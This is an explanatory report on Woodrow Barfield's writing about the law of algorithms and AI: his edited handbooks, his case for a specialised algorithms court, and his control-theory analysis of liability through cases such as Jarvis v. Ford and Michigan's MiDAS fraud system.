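# Woodrow Barfield on the law of artificial intelligence and algorithms

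## Barfield's career and the handbooks he edited

Woodrow Barfield is an engineer who writes about how the law should treat artificial intelligence, algorithms and robots. He holds a PhD in engineering, a JD (the professional degree of American lawyers) and an LLM, a master's in law. Early in his career he won the National Science Foundation's Presidential Young Investigator Award. At the University of Washington, where he is now emeritus, he headed the Sensory Engineering Laboratory, which worked on virtual and augmented reality displays. According to the contributor notes in Barfield, Weng and Pagallo's *The Cambridge Handbook of the Law, Policy, and Regulation for Human–Robot Interaction* (2024), he was a professor of engineering at Washington and at Duke University, and later held a visiting post in law and technology. Cambridge University Press's blog, Fifteen Eighty Four, instead describes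 him as a "full professor of engineering and law". He still uses engineering ideas in his legal writing. For example, a 2021 paper of his on liability draws on control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering machines by feedback.

### A delivery robot and a pedestrian

The central term in Barfield's work is "algorithm", a set of steps that turns an input into an output. He mostly uses it for computer code, but also for processes in living cells. If a delivery robot on a pavement fails to stop for a pedestrian and breaks their ankle, there is no driver to blame, because the robot is an autonomous system, a machine that acts with little or no human direction while it runs.

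If a programmer wrote the robot's rules by hand, one of them might be to brake if anything is closer than one metre. An investigator can find that line, work out that the robot needs two metres to stop at its usual speed, and explain the accident to a court. Now suppose the robot runs on a learned system, which is software whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of hand-written rules. Engineers gave it many street scenes with the pedestrians marked, and a training procedure adjusted its internal numbers until it reliably picked out pedestrians, without anyone writing down what a pedestrian looks like.

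This second robot may be a black box to the investigator, meaning that its inner workings are hidden or too complex to follow. The investigator can see the camera footage that went in and the command to the wheels that came out, but not how one led to the other. The pedestrian's lawyer faces the same problem if the code is readable but the maker refuses to disclose it.

The pedestrian can sue in negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The pedestrian must then identify a careless person or company, such as an operator who ignored a warning light or a maker who never tested the robot near parked vans. If everyone was careful and nobody could have foreseen the failure, the claim is unlikely to succeed. Strict products liability makes the maker or seller of a defective product liable for the harm it causes without proof of carelessness, but the pedestrian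 must still show a defect.

Lord Hodge, then a justice of the UK Supreme Court, doubts that this will be enough in most such cases. In his foreword to Barfield's *The Cambridge Handbook of the Law of Algorithms* (2020), he argues that a "thinking algorithm" may cause damage through its own analysis of data, without being defective and without its creator foreseeing or controlling what it does. The pedestrian's lawyer could reply that a robot that runs into people is defective whatever the reason. Much then depends on what a court will accept as a defect in software that nobody wrote line by line.

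The pedestrian could sue the robot only if it were a legal person, meaning anything that can hold rights and duties under the law, such as a human being or a company. A legislature could in principle make robots legal persons, but a judgment against a robot would be worth nothing unless the robot had money or insurance. Hodge lists separate legal personality for some programs, compulsory insurance, and compensation without proof of fault among the options that governments may want to consider. He also warns that strict liability may set too high a standard, particularly in financial services, where losses could be far larger than those from a driverless car and commercial insurers might refuse the risk.

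### Three maps of the field

Barfield edited the *Research Handbook on the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (Barfield and Pagallo, 2018) with Ugo Pagallo, a professor of jurisprudence at the University of Turin. Its 25 chapters are arranged in five parts: an introduction, regulation, fundamental rights and constitutional law, intellectual property, and applications. Much of the book is about what legal status AI systems might have. Robert van den Hoven van Genderen writes on legal personhood for robots, S.J. Blodgett-Ford on a right to privacy for AI itself, and Toni Massaro and Helen Norton on AI and the First Amendment, the American constitutional guarantee of free speech. Other chapters cover more everyday commercial law. For instance, Maurice Stucke and Ariel Ezrachi write on pricing algorithms that could keep prices high without any agreement between sellers.

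Barfield was the sole editor of the Cambridge handbook, which came out in late 2020 with a 2021 imprint date. Its 35 chapters are divided into six parts: an introduction that sets "the stage for a law of algorithms"; business, regulation and decision-making; intellectual property; criminal law and torts; constitutional law and human rights; and applications and future directions. In the opening chapter, Barfield and his daughter, Jessica Barfield, argue for treating algorithms as a legal field of their own.

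Barfield's handbook is organised around algorithms rather than AI, so it also covers a lot of ordinary software, including its use by government. Six of the ten chapters in the part on business and decision-making are about government, from administrative law to the translation of statutes into program code. Andrea Roth writes on algorithms in criminal trials and Christopher Slobogin on algorithms that estimate a person's risk of offending. Three chapters deal with torts, which are civil wrongs such as negligence. In two of these, Karni Chagal-Feferkorn considers when an algorithm that does damage needs special legal treatment and whether a standard of reasonableness can apply to it. The worry that algorithms are a "black box" recurs across the volume, and the index lists the term in twelve of the 35 chapters and in every part except intellectual property.

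By the second edition of the *Research Handbook*, Barfield and Pagallo (2025) had redrawn the map almost completely. Its 31 chapters fall into four parts: law's governance of AI, the interplay between AI and the law, crimes, contracts and torts, and business law with intellectual property. The part on fundamental rights and constitutional law is gone. Sorting the chapters of both editions by the subject that each title announces gives a rough measure of the change:

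| Subject in the chapter title | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 3 | 0 |
| Free speech | 1 | 0 |
| Legal personhood or AI "persons" | 2 | 0 |
| Intellectual property | 5 | 3 |
| Criminal law | 1 | 2 |
| Contracts and sales | 1 | 2 |
| Civil liability | 0 | 2 |
| The EU AI Act | 0 | 1 |
| Generative AI | 0 | 1 |

The new chapters include Nathalie Nevejans's critical overview of the AI Act, the European Union's general statute on AI systems. Jakob Mökander, Justin Curl and Mihir Kshirsagar present a plan for auditing generative AI, which produces text and images. Teresa Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell covers civil liability, and Ronald Loui suggests additions to a proposed EU directive on AI liability that never became law.

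The most likely explanation is that there was much more law to write about by 2025. In 2018, authors on AI and the law often had to ask what courts might one day do, but seven years later they had a European statute to criticise and lawsuits over the training of language models to discuss. Twelve of the first edition's authors returned for the second, and some of them changed subject accordingly. Blodgett-Ford, who had written on privacy rights for AI, now wrote on fair use, the American defence to copyright infringement, and on the *New York Times*'s suit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Antje von Ungern-Sternberg moved from the hard choices raised by self-driving cars to automated law enforcement.

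This comparison is based on titles, which can mislead. Von Ungern-Sternberg's new chapter discusses fundamental rights in the EU at length, although its title doesn't mention rights. Personhood comes up briefly in Barfield's opening chapter, which is mainly about the growth of computing power and what it means for the law, and again in Eliza Mik's chapter on contracts. The contributors therefore still discuss rights and personhood, but these topics no longer have a separate place in the book.

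### The textbook and the robot handbook

In 2020 Barfield and Pagallo published a short textbook, *Advanced Introduction to Law and Artificial Intelligence*, which includes a chapter on personhood. Its eleven chapters cover the usual branches of law, including human rights, data protection, tort, crime, copyright and patents, with cases and statutes from the United States, the European Union, Japan and China. The last chapter looks ahead "towards a law of artificial intelligence", a phrase Barfield had used as the title of his opening chapter in 2018.

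The 2024 handbook on human–robot interaction, which Barfield edited with Pagallo and Yueh-Hsuan Weng, a legal scholar at Kyushu University, is the largest of the collections, with 46 chapters in four parts. Barfield and colleagues' introduction limits its subject to AI-enabled robots that are expressive, look like humans and lead people to treat them as human, which would exclude a wheeled robot that carries groceries. Introducing the handbook on the publisher's blog, Barfield (2024) argues that lawmakers should watch the interaction as well as the machine, because people react to humanoid robots as though they had minds, and even discriminate against them. The handbook therefore covers topics that few law books would include, such as robot romance, robots for babies, and a Catholic robot called SanTO. Two chapters also return to personhood, one by Simon Chesterman on what he calls the "android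 fallacy" and one by Tatsuhiko Inatani on getting past the personhood debate altogether. The book appeared only months before the second edition of the *Research Handbook*, so the lack of a personhood chapter in that edition is poor evidence that Barfield had lost interest in the question.

### What reviewers made of them

The most pointed criticism of any of these books comes from a review of a competing book, Charles Kerrigan's *Artificial Intelligence: Law and Regulation*. The reviewer, Amber Kennedy Madole (2024), a law librarian at the University of Southern California, compared it with the first *Research Handbook* in the *International Journal of Legal Information*, which had published Joe Nugent's review of the *Research Handbook* in 2019. Madole found the *Research Handbook* academic, written mainly by law professors who fit AI into existing legal categories, and "more of a descriptive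 work than a prospective one". Madole thought Kerrigan's book, which has more practitioners among its authors, looked much further ahead.

That is fair to a good part of the 2018 volume, such as the chapter on how the American sales code applies to connected devices. It is less fair to the chapters on AI directors in the boardroom and privacy rights for machines, which are very forward-looking. Madole also reports an argument from Kerrigan's book that looking at AI through one practice area at a time distorts the technology. If that is right, it counts against all of Barfield's handbooks, because each gives much of its space to separate branches of law. But Kerrigan's book does the same, by Madole's own description, and a lawyer with a personal injury case will want to look up tort law.

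The textbook got a warmer reception, at least in the extracts its publisher printed. Carolin Kemper (2021), reviewing it in the journal *Prometheus*, praised it for setting out current law and the main decisions in a way that students and non-lawyers can follow, and called it "a great starting point". Her praise is for the book as an overview and gives little indication of whether Barfield and Pagallo's own arguments succeed. The publisher also quotes Giovanni Sartor, a legal scholar at Bologna, who called the book a must-read for technology lawyers. Sartor later co-wrote a chapter for the 2025 *Research Handbook*, so the compliment comes from someone in the same professional circle. A bookseller's page for *The Cambridge Handbook of the Law of Algorithms* quotes two phrases from S. Clerc's notice in the magazine *Choice*, "timely" and "Highly recommended".

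### What an editor's books show about the editor

None of this is direct evidence of what Barfield thinks. Barfield writes in the preface to the Cambridge volume that his goal was to give legal scholars "a forum in which to discuss in some detail their views", which may well conflict with his or with one another's. He may not share Hodge's doubts about products liability, and he did not take a side on personhood by printing Chesterman next to Inatani.

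Barfield's opening chapters take up about 38 pages of the 2018 *Research Handbook*, 13 of the Cambridge handbook and 11 of the 2025 edition. Together they make up about 62 of roughly 2,200 pages, and he co-wrote the 13 in the Cambridge handbook. His three chapters in the 2024 handbook are all co-written.

An editor chooses a handbook's subjects, their order and, to some extent, who writes about them. Barfield's choices show that he thinks algorithms deserve a handbook of their own and that he expects its readers to include legislators as well as lawyers and students. Evidence of what he thinks the law should be has to come from the chapters and papers he wrote himself or with Pagallo or Jessica Barfield, and the positions in the co-written ones belong to both writers.

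## The case for a separate law of algorithms

Barfield makes his fullest argument for treating algorithms as a legal field in *An Introduction to Law and Algorithms*, which he and Jessica Barfield wrote as the opening chapter of the Cambridge handbook. They start from the view that software already helps decide who gets credit or housing and how long a convicted person's sentence will be, and that it steers cars and surgical robots. People have gone to court over algorithms in patent, free speech, civil rights, employment and criminal cases. They see a "law of algorithms" forming out of these disputes and the rules that legislators are starting to discuss, though they say it is at an early stage.

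They then argue that when an algorithm has caused harm or made something of value, the court should examine that particular algorithm and ask which part of it matters for that kind of case. A copyright dispute may depend on the part that did the creative work, and an injury claim on the part that acted without human supervision. In a discrimination case, they want the court to ask where in the code the bias appears. They are less sure about free speech, and ask whether a court should ignore the code and consider only the machine's output.

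They compare this work to statutory construction, in which judges settle what the words of a statute mean. The comparison is limited, because judges have to interpret a statute when people disagree about what its words mean, and those words are the law, whereas anyone can run code and see what it does. The parties are more likely to disagree about why someone wrote the code that way, and whether a careful person would have. The chapter's other comparison, with patent claims, is closer, because a claim to a process lists its steps and a court can check whether the defendant's process has the same ones.

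### Nine lines of code

To show what a court could learn from code, Barfield and Barfield print a short function called find_max. Here it is with two misprints corrected and plainer names for the variables:

```
def find_max(numbers):
    if len(numbers) == 1:
        return numbers[0]
    first = numbers[0]
    best_of_rest = find_max(numbers[1:])
    if first > best_of_rest:
        return first
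    else:
        return best_of_rest
```

The function takes a list of numbers and returns the largest. `numbers[0]` is the first number on the list and `numbers[1:]` is everything after it. The function is recursive, meaning that it calls itself on a smaller version of the same problem. With the list [3, 8, 5], it runs like this:

1. The first call stores 3 and calls the function again on [8, 5].
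2. The second call stores 8 and calls the function again on [5].
3. The third call has a list with one number, so it returns 5.
4. The second call compares 8 with 5 and returns 8.
5. The first call compares 3 with 8 and returns 8, which is the answer.

Each call works on a list one item shorter than the last, so a list of *n* numbers shrinks to a single number after *n* − 1 further calls, and the function then stops calling itself. The Barfields think this matters in litigation because it gives the court a definite end result to consider.

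An empty list breaks the function. Its length is 0, not 1, so the program skips the first `return` and looks for the first item on a list that has none, which produces an error. The Barfields say that the list must contain at least one number, but nothing in the code checks for this. Suppose a hospital uses the function to find a patient's highest temperature, and it crashes because no nurse has entered a reading. The court could see from the code exactly what went wrong but not whose mistake it was, since the hospital may have promised the programmer that the list would never be empty. Very long lists can also crash the function, because Python, the language of the example, by default allows only about a thousand nested calls, a limit that doesn't appear in the function's code.

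A reader can learn even less about purpose from the code. The Barfields describe find_max as a function for positive numbers, but it also works on negative ones. The same nine lines could pick the winning bid at an auction or the highest rent that a group of landlords thinks it can charge. A court would need emails, design documents or testimony to know which. Code is better evidence of intent when it contains something hard to explain innocently, such as a line that takes points off every loan applicant of a certain religion. The Barfields accept that code is only circumstantial evidence of what a programmer was thinking, which seems right.

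### When nobody wrote the lines

They acknowledge that their argument is much harder to make for learned systems. If deep learning produced the algorithm, the code may not reveal any person's intent. They ask whether a court should then look for the "intent" of the non-human system, and report the view that this makes sense only if the system is a legal person.

Engineers could replace find_max with a neural network trained on a million lists with the largest number marked. The code that runs the network would consist mostly of instructions to multiply and add. As with the trained delivery robot, an expert who read that code aloud in court would tell the jury almost nothing about why the network chose 5 over 8. In the handbook's next chapter, *The Opinion of Machines* (2020), the California judge Curtis Karnow describes neural networks as gaining skills that no human could program directly.

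As of late 2026, researchers can interpret more of such networks than they could when the handbook came out. They can often find neurons or patterns of activity that respond to something recognisable, and can test what they find by changing the activity and watching the output. They still can't turn a large network into a complete set of rules that a judge could read. A model's written account of its reasoning may also leave out what produced its answer.

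The court still has evidence of human choices. People picked the training data, decided what the system would be rewarded for and chose which tests to run before release. If a lender trained its system on decades of biased decisions, the bias may not appear in any line of code, but the lender's records will show where the data came from. Barfield and Barfield warn that flawed training data can reproduce human bias. Their question about which part of the algorithm caused the wrong is still useful for learned systems, if "the algorithm" includes the data and the training.

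### A court for algorithms

The Barfields' most concrete proposal is a specialised court. Their example is a robot that damages property by using too much force. Its vision, its model of force and its movements depend on mathematics that judges and jurors without technical training can't follow, and the fault may lie in how several algorithms worked together. They point out that the United States already has a Tax Court, a Bankruptcy Court, a Court of Federal Claims and a Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, and used to have a Board of Patent Appeals and Interferences. They also cite Ryan Calo, a law professor who has called for a federal robotics agency.

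Lord Hodge's foreword to Barfield's handbook partly supports the worry behind this argument. Hodge expects judges and lawyers to struggle with code and to need more expert evidence, and he warns that the cost and complexity of such cases could become a serious barrier to justice. If a court had its own engineers, an injured pedestrian might not have to pay for several of their own.

However, most of the courts on the Barfields' list specialise in a branch of law. A Tax Court judge hears only tax disputes and gets to know the tax code very well. A judge in an algorithms court would have to rule on both prison sentences and price-fixing claims, and would know less about either than the judges who hear such cases now. Parties would also often argue about which cases belong there, since software plays some part in most commercial disputes. A cheaper option is for ordinary courts to appoint neutral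 technical experts, which American federal judges can already do.

A court also sees a system only after someone has sued. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, focuses more on the institutions that regulators need beforehand, such as a register of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. A register would let a government see which systems exist and who built them, though it wouldn't settle who pays for an injury.

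### The cases offered as evidence

Barfield and Barfield cite lawsuits under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 as evidence that the field already exists. Liu (2024) explains in *Ninth Circuit Finds That Facebook's "Face Signature" Technology Does Not Violate Illinois BIPA* that the act requires written authorisation before anyone collects a person's fingerprint, voiceprint or scan of face geometry, among other things. Individuals can sue, and the Barfields give the damages as $1,000 per violation, or $5,000 if the violation was intentional or reckless. They concede that the act never mentions algorithms, but argue that nobody would have needed it if algorithms didn't collect and analyse this data.

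The Barfields' cases are weak evidence for a law of algorithms. In one, the theme park company Six Flags had taken visitors' thumbprints without informed consent, and the Illinois Supreme Court held that visitors could sue without proving any further injury. In another, a federal court dismissed a claim over Google's face scans because the users lacked standing, the right to bring the case. As the Barfields describe them, neither ruling depended on how the software worked. On its face, the Illinois biometric privacy act would also apply to a company that kept inked fingerprints on paper.

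A later case supports their argument better. They mention a suit over Tag Suggestions, Facebook's feature for suggesting the names of people in users' photos. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, described how the same feature worked in four stages. The software first looked for a face and cropped it, then centred and scaled it. At the third stage it turned the face into a string of numbers called a face signature, which it could then use to look for a match among the user's friends. The judges focused on the third stage. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, they held that the act didn't cover face signatures because nobody could use them to identify a person.

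This is very close to asking which part of the algorithm matters, but the judges didn't need to read the code. MediaPost's *Court Sides With Meta In Biometric Privacy Battle Over 'Face Signatures'* reports that they pointed to a product manager's declaration that called a face signature an abstract numerical representation. They took the legal test from the text of the Illinois act. The case suggests that an ordinary court can examine the separate parts of a system when a statute gives it a reason to, though it may have to rely on the company's own description.

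The other main example is *Association for Molecular Pathology v. Myriad Genetics, Inc* (2013). Myriad had found the location and sequence of two human genes, mutations of which raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. The U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether a naturally occurring piece of DNA could be patented once someone had isolated it. The justices ruled unanimously that it could not, according to SCOTUSblog's page on the case, but they allowed patents on complementary DNA, a synthetic form. Barfield and Barfield present this as a case about an algorithm because DNA contains the instructions for making proteins.

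That is the Barfields' own reading, and the judgment doesn't support it well. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Association for Molecular Pathology v. Myriad Genetics, Inc* (2013) quotes the Court's statement that the case involved no method claims. A method claim covers a series of steps, so it is the type of patent claim most like an algorithm. The justices were deciding who could own a substance. The Barfields had a better example in *Gottschalk v. Benson*, a 1972 patent case in which the Supreme Court defined an algorithm as a procedure for solving a given type of mathematical problem.

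Defining an algorithm as any set of steps that produces an output is too broad, because the definition then includes recipes and the procedure for filling in a tax return. Barfield (2020), in *Algorithms Reaching into Society, our Bodies and our Brain*, goes further and describes trillions of algorithmic processes inside the human body. He wants one law of algorithms to cover biased decisions, the ownership of machine-made paintings, and whether someone could edit a person's memories through a brain implant, which leaves the subject without a clear boundary. The chapter's first sentence has a much better definition, since it refers to algorithms that control smart machines, replace human decision-makers or affect people's legal rights. This would exclude processes in living cells and very little of what he wants the law to address.

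### The law of the horse

Even the narrower subject faces an old objection. In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, a talk to a conference on internet law, the federal appeals judge Easterbrook (1996) recalled a dean at the University of Chicago who was proud that the law school offered no course in "The Law of the Horse". Courts have decided many cases about people who sell horses, race them or get kicked by them. Easterbrook argued that a course collecting these cases would be shallow, and that even a future horse trader would do better to study property, contract and tort, because the principles that decide the cases come from those fields.

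He also distrusted lawyers' beliefs about technology: "The blind are not good trailblazers." The copyright rules for photocopying were still unsettled, so he saw little hope of designing special rules for computer networks, which were changing much faster. He advised developing sound intellectual property law and then applying it to networks. He did want some changes, including clearer property rights in internet addresses, so that people could make their own bargains.

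The Barfields' own examples support this objection. A lawyer who sues over a biased sentencing program needs constitutional law, and one who sues over a delivery robot needs tort law. Studying the two cases together because both involve software might not help much with either.

Lessig (1999), in *The Law of the Horse*, replied that lawyers can learn something general from the internet. Four things constrain what people do: law, social norms, prices and what he calls architecture, the physical or technical setup of a place. A shopkeeper can usually see that a customer is a child and refuse to sell pornography. On the internet of the 1990s, a website's operator couldn't, so a ban on selling pornography to children failed there. But programmers had made the internet that way and could change it. Code therefore works as a kind of regulation, and people may not notice that anyone chose it. Lessig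 gives the example of an AOL chat room that admitted only 23 people. Users would probably assume that chat rooms had to have this limit, although a programmer could as easily have set it at 230. A government could also hide its own rules in code and avoid the political consequences.

This reply doesn't justify every new field. In the introduction to *The Law of the Horse*, Lessig says that he is not defending the law of the horse and that his claim is specific to cyberspace. To use his argument, the Barfields would need to show that studying algorithms teaches lawyers something about the rest of the law. A long list of disputes about algorithms isn't enough, because Easterbrook could make a similar list for horses.

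They do have a possible answer to Easterbrook, although they don't develop it as one. Many legal rules assume that a harmful decision was made by a person who had reasons and can be questioned about them. Learned systems break that assumption in criminal, discrimination and competition law. Studying these areas together could show how much each depends on proof of intent, and where proof of a bad outcome would be enough. That is a good reason for a course or a handbook, but a weaker one for a separate court, and it doesn't require a separate set of legal rules.

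### Precedent or legislation

Barfield and Barfield think that each lawsuit over an algorithm adds to the new field by setting a precedent for later ones. But Hodge, in his foreword to Barfield's handbook, is not persuaded that "piecemeal, interstitial, legal innovation by the courts" can deliver what is needed in a realistic time. He wants carefully considered law reform, with international conventions and model laws where the technology serves cross-border finance and trade. He also wonders whether governments can recruit regulators able to keep up.

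The Illinois litigation mostly supports Hodge's view. It arose because a legislature passed an act and let individuals sue under it. Sixteen years later, despite the accumulated precedent, the courts were still working out what the act covers. *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit* (2024), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, noted that the Ninth Circuit isn't the leading authority on an Illinois statute and that other courts might refuse to follow its decision in *Zellmer*.

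The two positions are partly compatible, because the Barfields also write for legislators, and judges will have to interpret whatever legislators pass. Hodge goes through contract, tort and property in turn and says what each may need, rather than arguing for a single law of algorithms. His approach is closer to Easterbrook's way of dividing up the law, though Hodge wants far more legislation than Easterbrook did.

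### Computing power as a legal trigger

According to the abstract of *A computational thinking approach for law and artificial intelligence* (Barfield, 2025), legal scholars and legislators should learn key concepts in computing so that they can write laws that stay relevant as AI changes. Easterbrook thought lawyers' ignorance of computers was a reason to hold back, whereas Barfield wants to correct it. He also argues that growing computing resources will lead to AI systems that make decisions without human input or supervision.

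Some laws already impose duties based on computing power. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). A computer that performs 10¹⁸ of them per second would need almost four months to reach that total. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold for a "frontier model" ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The comparison with Barfield is this report's own, since his abstract mentions neither law.

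Both laws fit his view that legislators need some grasp of computing, since nobody could set or criticise such a threshold without it. They give less support to his link between computing power and autonomy. A delivery robot may run on a model far below either threshold and still cross roads with no human in control, while a language model can be well above both even if a person reads every answer before acting on it. How much a system does on its own also depends on what its owner connects it to and allows it to do.

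The thresholds are a rough guide to how capable a model might be, and they can go out of date as engineers learn to get more from the same amount of computing. The EU act allows for this by letting the European Commission change the threshold and designate models that fall below it. The thresholds are practical because a regulator can apply them using a developer's training records, without understanding how the model works internally.

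## Who is liable when an autonomous system does harm

Barfield thinks that a court deciding who pays for an injury, unlike a regulator applying a computing threshold, usually has to look inside the system. In his 2021 paper on control theory, he argues that the law should consider not only what an AI system does but also its data, its algorithms and how its parts control one another. Lawyers often call such systems black boxes, but he thinks they could understand more of how they work by learning how engineers describe machines that correct themselves.

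### The feedback loop

One of his examples is cruise control. The driver chooses a speed, say 100 km/h, as the input, or set point. A sensor measures the car's actual speed, and the system subtracts this from the set point to get the error signal. The controller turns the error into a throttle command. Its gain is how strongly it reacts, here the percentage points of throttle it adds for each km/h of error. The car's new speed is the output, which the sensor measures again.

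Barfield gives the rule for a simple "proportional" controller:

c(t) = Kc · e(t) + cs

Here c(t) is the command at time t, e(t) is the error, Kc is the gain, and cs is the command that holds the system steady when there is no error.

Suppose a car needs 30% throttle to hold 100 km/h on the flat and 40% on a hill, ignoring the fact that a slower car needs less throttle. At the foot of the hill the error is still zero, so the controller gives 30% and the car slows down. With a gain of 2 points per km/h, the throttle reaches 34% once the car has lost 2 km/h, and 40% once it has lost 5. The car then stays at 95 km/h. It can't get back to 100, because with no error the controller would return the throttle to 30%. With a gain of 10, an error of 1 km/h adds the missing 10 points, so the car settles at 99.

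But high gain can make a car's speed oscillate. The car takes a moment to respond to the throttle, so a controller that applies a lot of throttle during that moment can overshoot the set speed, cut the throttle, let the speed drop too low and then apply too much again. Barfield warns that this kind of oscillation could break something.

The 5 km/h shortfall is not a manufacturing defect, because every part works as the maker intended. An injured person would have to challenge the design, and an expert could suggest an alternative. Many controllers add an "integral" term, which sums past errors and keeps raising the throttle until the error is gone. Barfield mentions such controllers but leaves the details out of his tutorial. Whether a maker should have used one depends on the machine. A car that climbs a hill at 95 km/h endangers nobody, but it would be hard to defend a surgical robot that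 stopped 5 mm from where the surgeon sent it. A court can use the equation to calculate how large the error will be, but it still has to decide how much error is acceptable.

An open-loop system never compares its output with what its owner wanted. A toaster on a timer heats for two minutes even if the bread is burning. Feedforward control measures a disturbance and acts before the disturbance has any effect. For example, a cruise control can use GPS to adjust the throttle just before a hill. This works only if the system predicts the disturbance correctly, so engineers often combine it with feedback.

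### From parts to legal theories

Barfield connects faults in the loop to different kinds of legal claim:

| What went wrong | Where Barfield thinks it leads |
|---|---|
| The controller malfunctions | Strict products liability or negligence, depending on the facts |
| The controller works as designed but someone is still hurt | Other parts of the design, or operator error |
| The designer did not allow for a disturbance | Negligence, if the designer should have foreseen it |
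| The system has no feedback loop | Negligence in design |
| The machine is too damaged to examine | Malfunction liability |

Malfunction liability lets the injured person prove a defect indirectly, from the malfunction itself or by ruling out misuse and other likely causes. The row on disturbances fits existing law well, since negligence already depends on what the defendant could have foreseen. Barfield cites a case in which an industrial robot killed a factory worker in 1979. The worker's family accused the robot's makers of careless design and of failing to warn about foreseeable dangers, and a jury awarded the estate a large sum.

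Barfield's claim that harm from a missing feedback loop points to negligence and not to strict products liability is doubtful. He is discussing cases where the court has already ruled out a defect, but leaving out a sensor is a design choice and could itself be the defect. If a delivery robot never checks whether its brakes have slowed it down, an injured pedestrian's lawyer can argue that the design was defective and that a cheap speed sensor would have fixed it. Elsewhere in the same paper, Barfield accepts that a dangerous design can support a strict liability claim.

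### A minivan that took off

The main court case Barfield discusses is the Second Circuit's *Jarvis v. Ford Motor Company* (2002). Kathleen Jarvis testified that she started her six-day-old Ford Aerostar with her foot lightly on the brake, that it "took off", and that pumping the brakes didn't stop it. The van went about 330 feet and turned over in a ditch, and her head injury kept her from returning to her job. Ford said she had pressed the wrong pedal. Her electrical expert, Samuel Sero, thought stray current had reached the servo, the device that opens the throttle for the cruise control, which would have required two electrical faults at once. He had no physical evidence of either fault, but said they might leave no trace.

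In *Jarvis v. Ford Motor Co* (1999), in the Southern District of New York, the jury found that Ford had not designed the cruise control "in a defective manner" but had been negligent in designing it. It put 65% of the fault on Ford and 35% on Jarvis. The trial judge threw out the verdict for lack of evidence, but the appeals court restored it.

The verdict gives only weak support to Barfield's idea that a design can be negligent without being defective. The judge had told the jurors that negligence required them to find that the system "was defective when put on the market", so their two answers are hard to reconcile. The Second Circuit let the verdict stand because Ford had objected too late. It said the overlap between the two theories was unsettled in New York law, and one of the three judges wanted a new trial.

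The appeals court also held that Jarvis did not have to prove a specific defect. Under New York law, a jury may infer one if the product did not perform as its maker intended. Jarvis had her own testimony, that of five other Aerostar owners, and reports of sudden acceleration in 560 of the vans. When investigators asked her to put both feet on the accelerator, she had to place one on top of the other, but both fit on the brake.

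This weakens Barfield's claim that the court needed to understand the control system to resolve the dispute. Jarvis won although nobody established what had happened inside the van. Her theory also had little to do with feedback. According to Sero, bad wiring let current reach the servo before Jarvis had switched on the cruise control, so the system had no set speed to compare with anything.

The technical evidence still helped Jarvis. Negligence requires the jury to weigh the danger against the burden of preventing it, and Sero said that a switch costing a few dollars at most would have cut power to the servo when the cruise control was off. The judges added that she would have needed more scientific evidence if she had woken up with no memory of the crash and nobody had seen it. In a later sudden-acceleration case, the Second Circuit (2010) upheld a judgment for Ford after the trial judge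 had excluded evidence of other incidents. A pedestrian hit by a robot on an empty street may have no witnesses and no list of similar accidents, so Barfield's advice to look inside the machine is much more important for that person than it was for Jarvis.

### Forty thousand computer-made fraud findings

Barfield also discusses MiDAS, the program Michigan used from October 2013 to find fraud in unemployment benefits. He suggests that it may have run open-loop, meaning without feedback, but allows that it may have had some. The federal trial court, the Eastern District of Michigan, said that the program flagged a claim, sent the person a questionnaire, used logic trees to decide whether there was fraud, and started collecting money. According to the summary of the Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), it found fraud automatically if someone reported no income for any week of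 a quarter in which they had earned some. A person who worked in January, lost the job and truthfully reported no income in March would fit that pattern.

The questionnaire was a very bad form of feedback because, as the Sixth Circuit explains in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, failing to return it led to a finding of fraud.

People could also appeal to human officials, which gave the system a slower feedback loop. Grant Bauserman protested in time when the state demanded $19,910 from him in December 2014. The state took his tax refund the following June and only declared its decision void in September, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). Barfield's paper includes the control engineering term "dead time", the delay before a system responds, which lasted most of a year in Bauserman's case.

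The error rate usually quoted for MiDAS is 93%, which Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) traces to an initial state review. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives a more useful breakdown. The state reversed 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator, or about 70% overall. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat. MiDAS could detect an overpayment from wage records, but those records don't show intent, which fraud also requires.

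The lower figure for cases with an investigator partly supports Barfield's complaint that MiDAS lacked human supervision, though the two groups may have differed from the start, and 44% is still a terrible result. He is less convincing when he calls MiDAS a black box that may be beyond human understanding. It ran on rules that the agency had programmed, and anyone who read them carefully could have seen the problem before launch. That is a good reason to inspect a system's rules, but the argument doesn't depend on control theory.

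The main payout came from a claim that the state had violated people's right to due process, meaning fair notice and a chance to be heard, rather than from negligence or products liability. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held, by four votes to three, that people could sue the state for damages for such violations. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement that October (Michigan Attorney General, *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud*, 2022), and a judge gave final approval fifteen months later (Bridge Michigan, *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*, 2024). In the separate federal case, two agency supervisors escaped liability in 2023. The Sixth Circuit found that the four remaining plaintiffs had received notices and a chance to appeal before the state took anything, and that no clearly established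 law made those procedures inadequate. Claims against two private contractors were still pending then.

Barfield's third example also concerns due process. Eric Loomis objected to a Wisconsin judge's use of COMPAS, a program that scores the risk of reoffending, because its maker kept the method secret. Barfield says the secrecy may have violated Loomis's rights. The Wisconsin Supreme Court had rejected that argument in 2016. It let judges consider the scores if they received written warnings about the program's limits and did not treat a score as decisive. Barfield's paper doesn't explore the court's approach of restricting the use of a black box's output.

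### Systems without a set point

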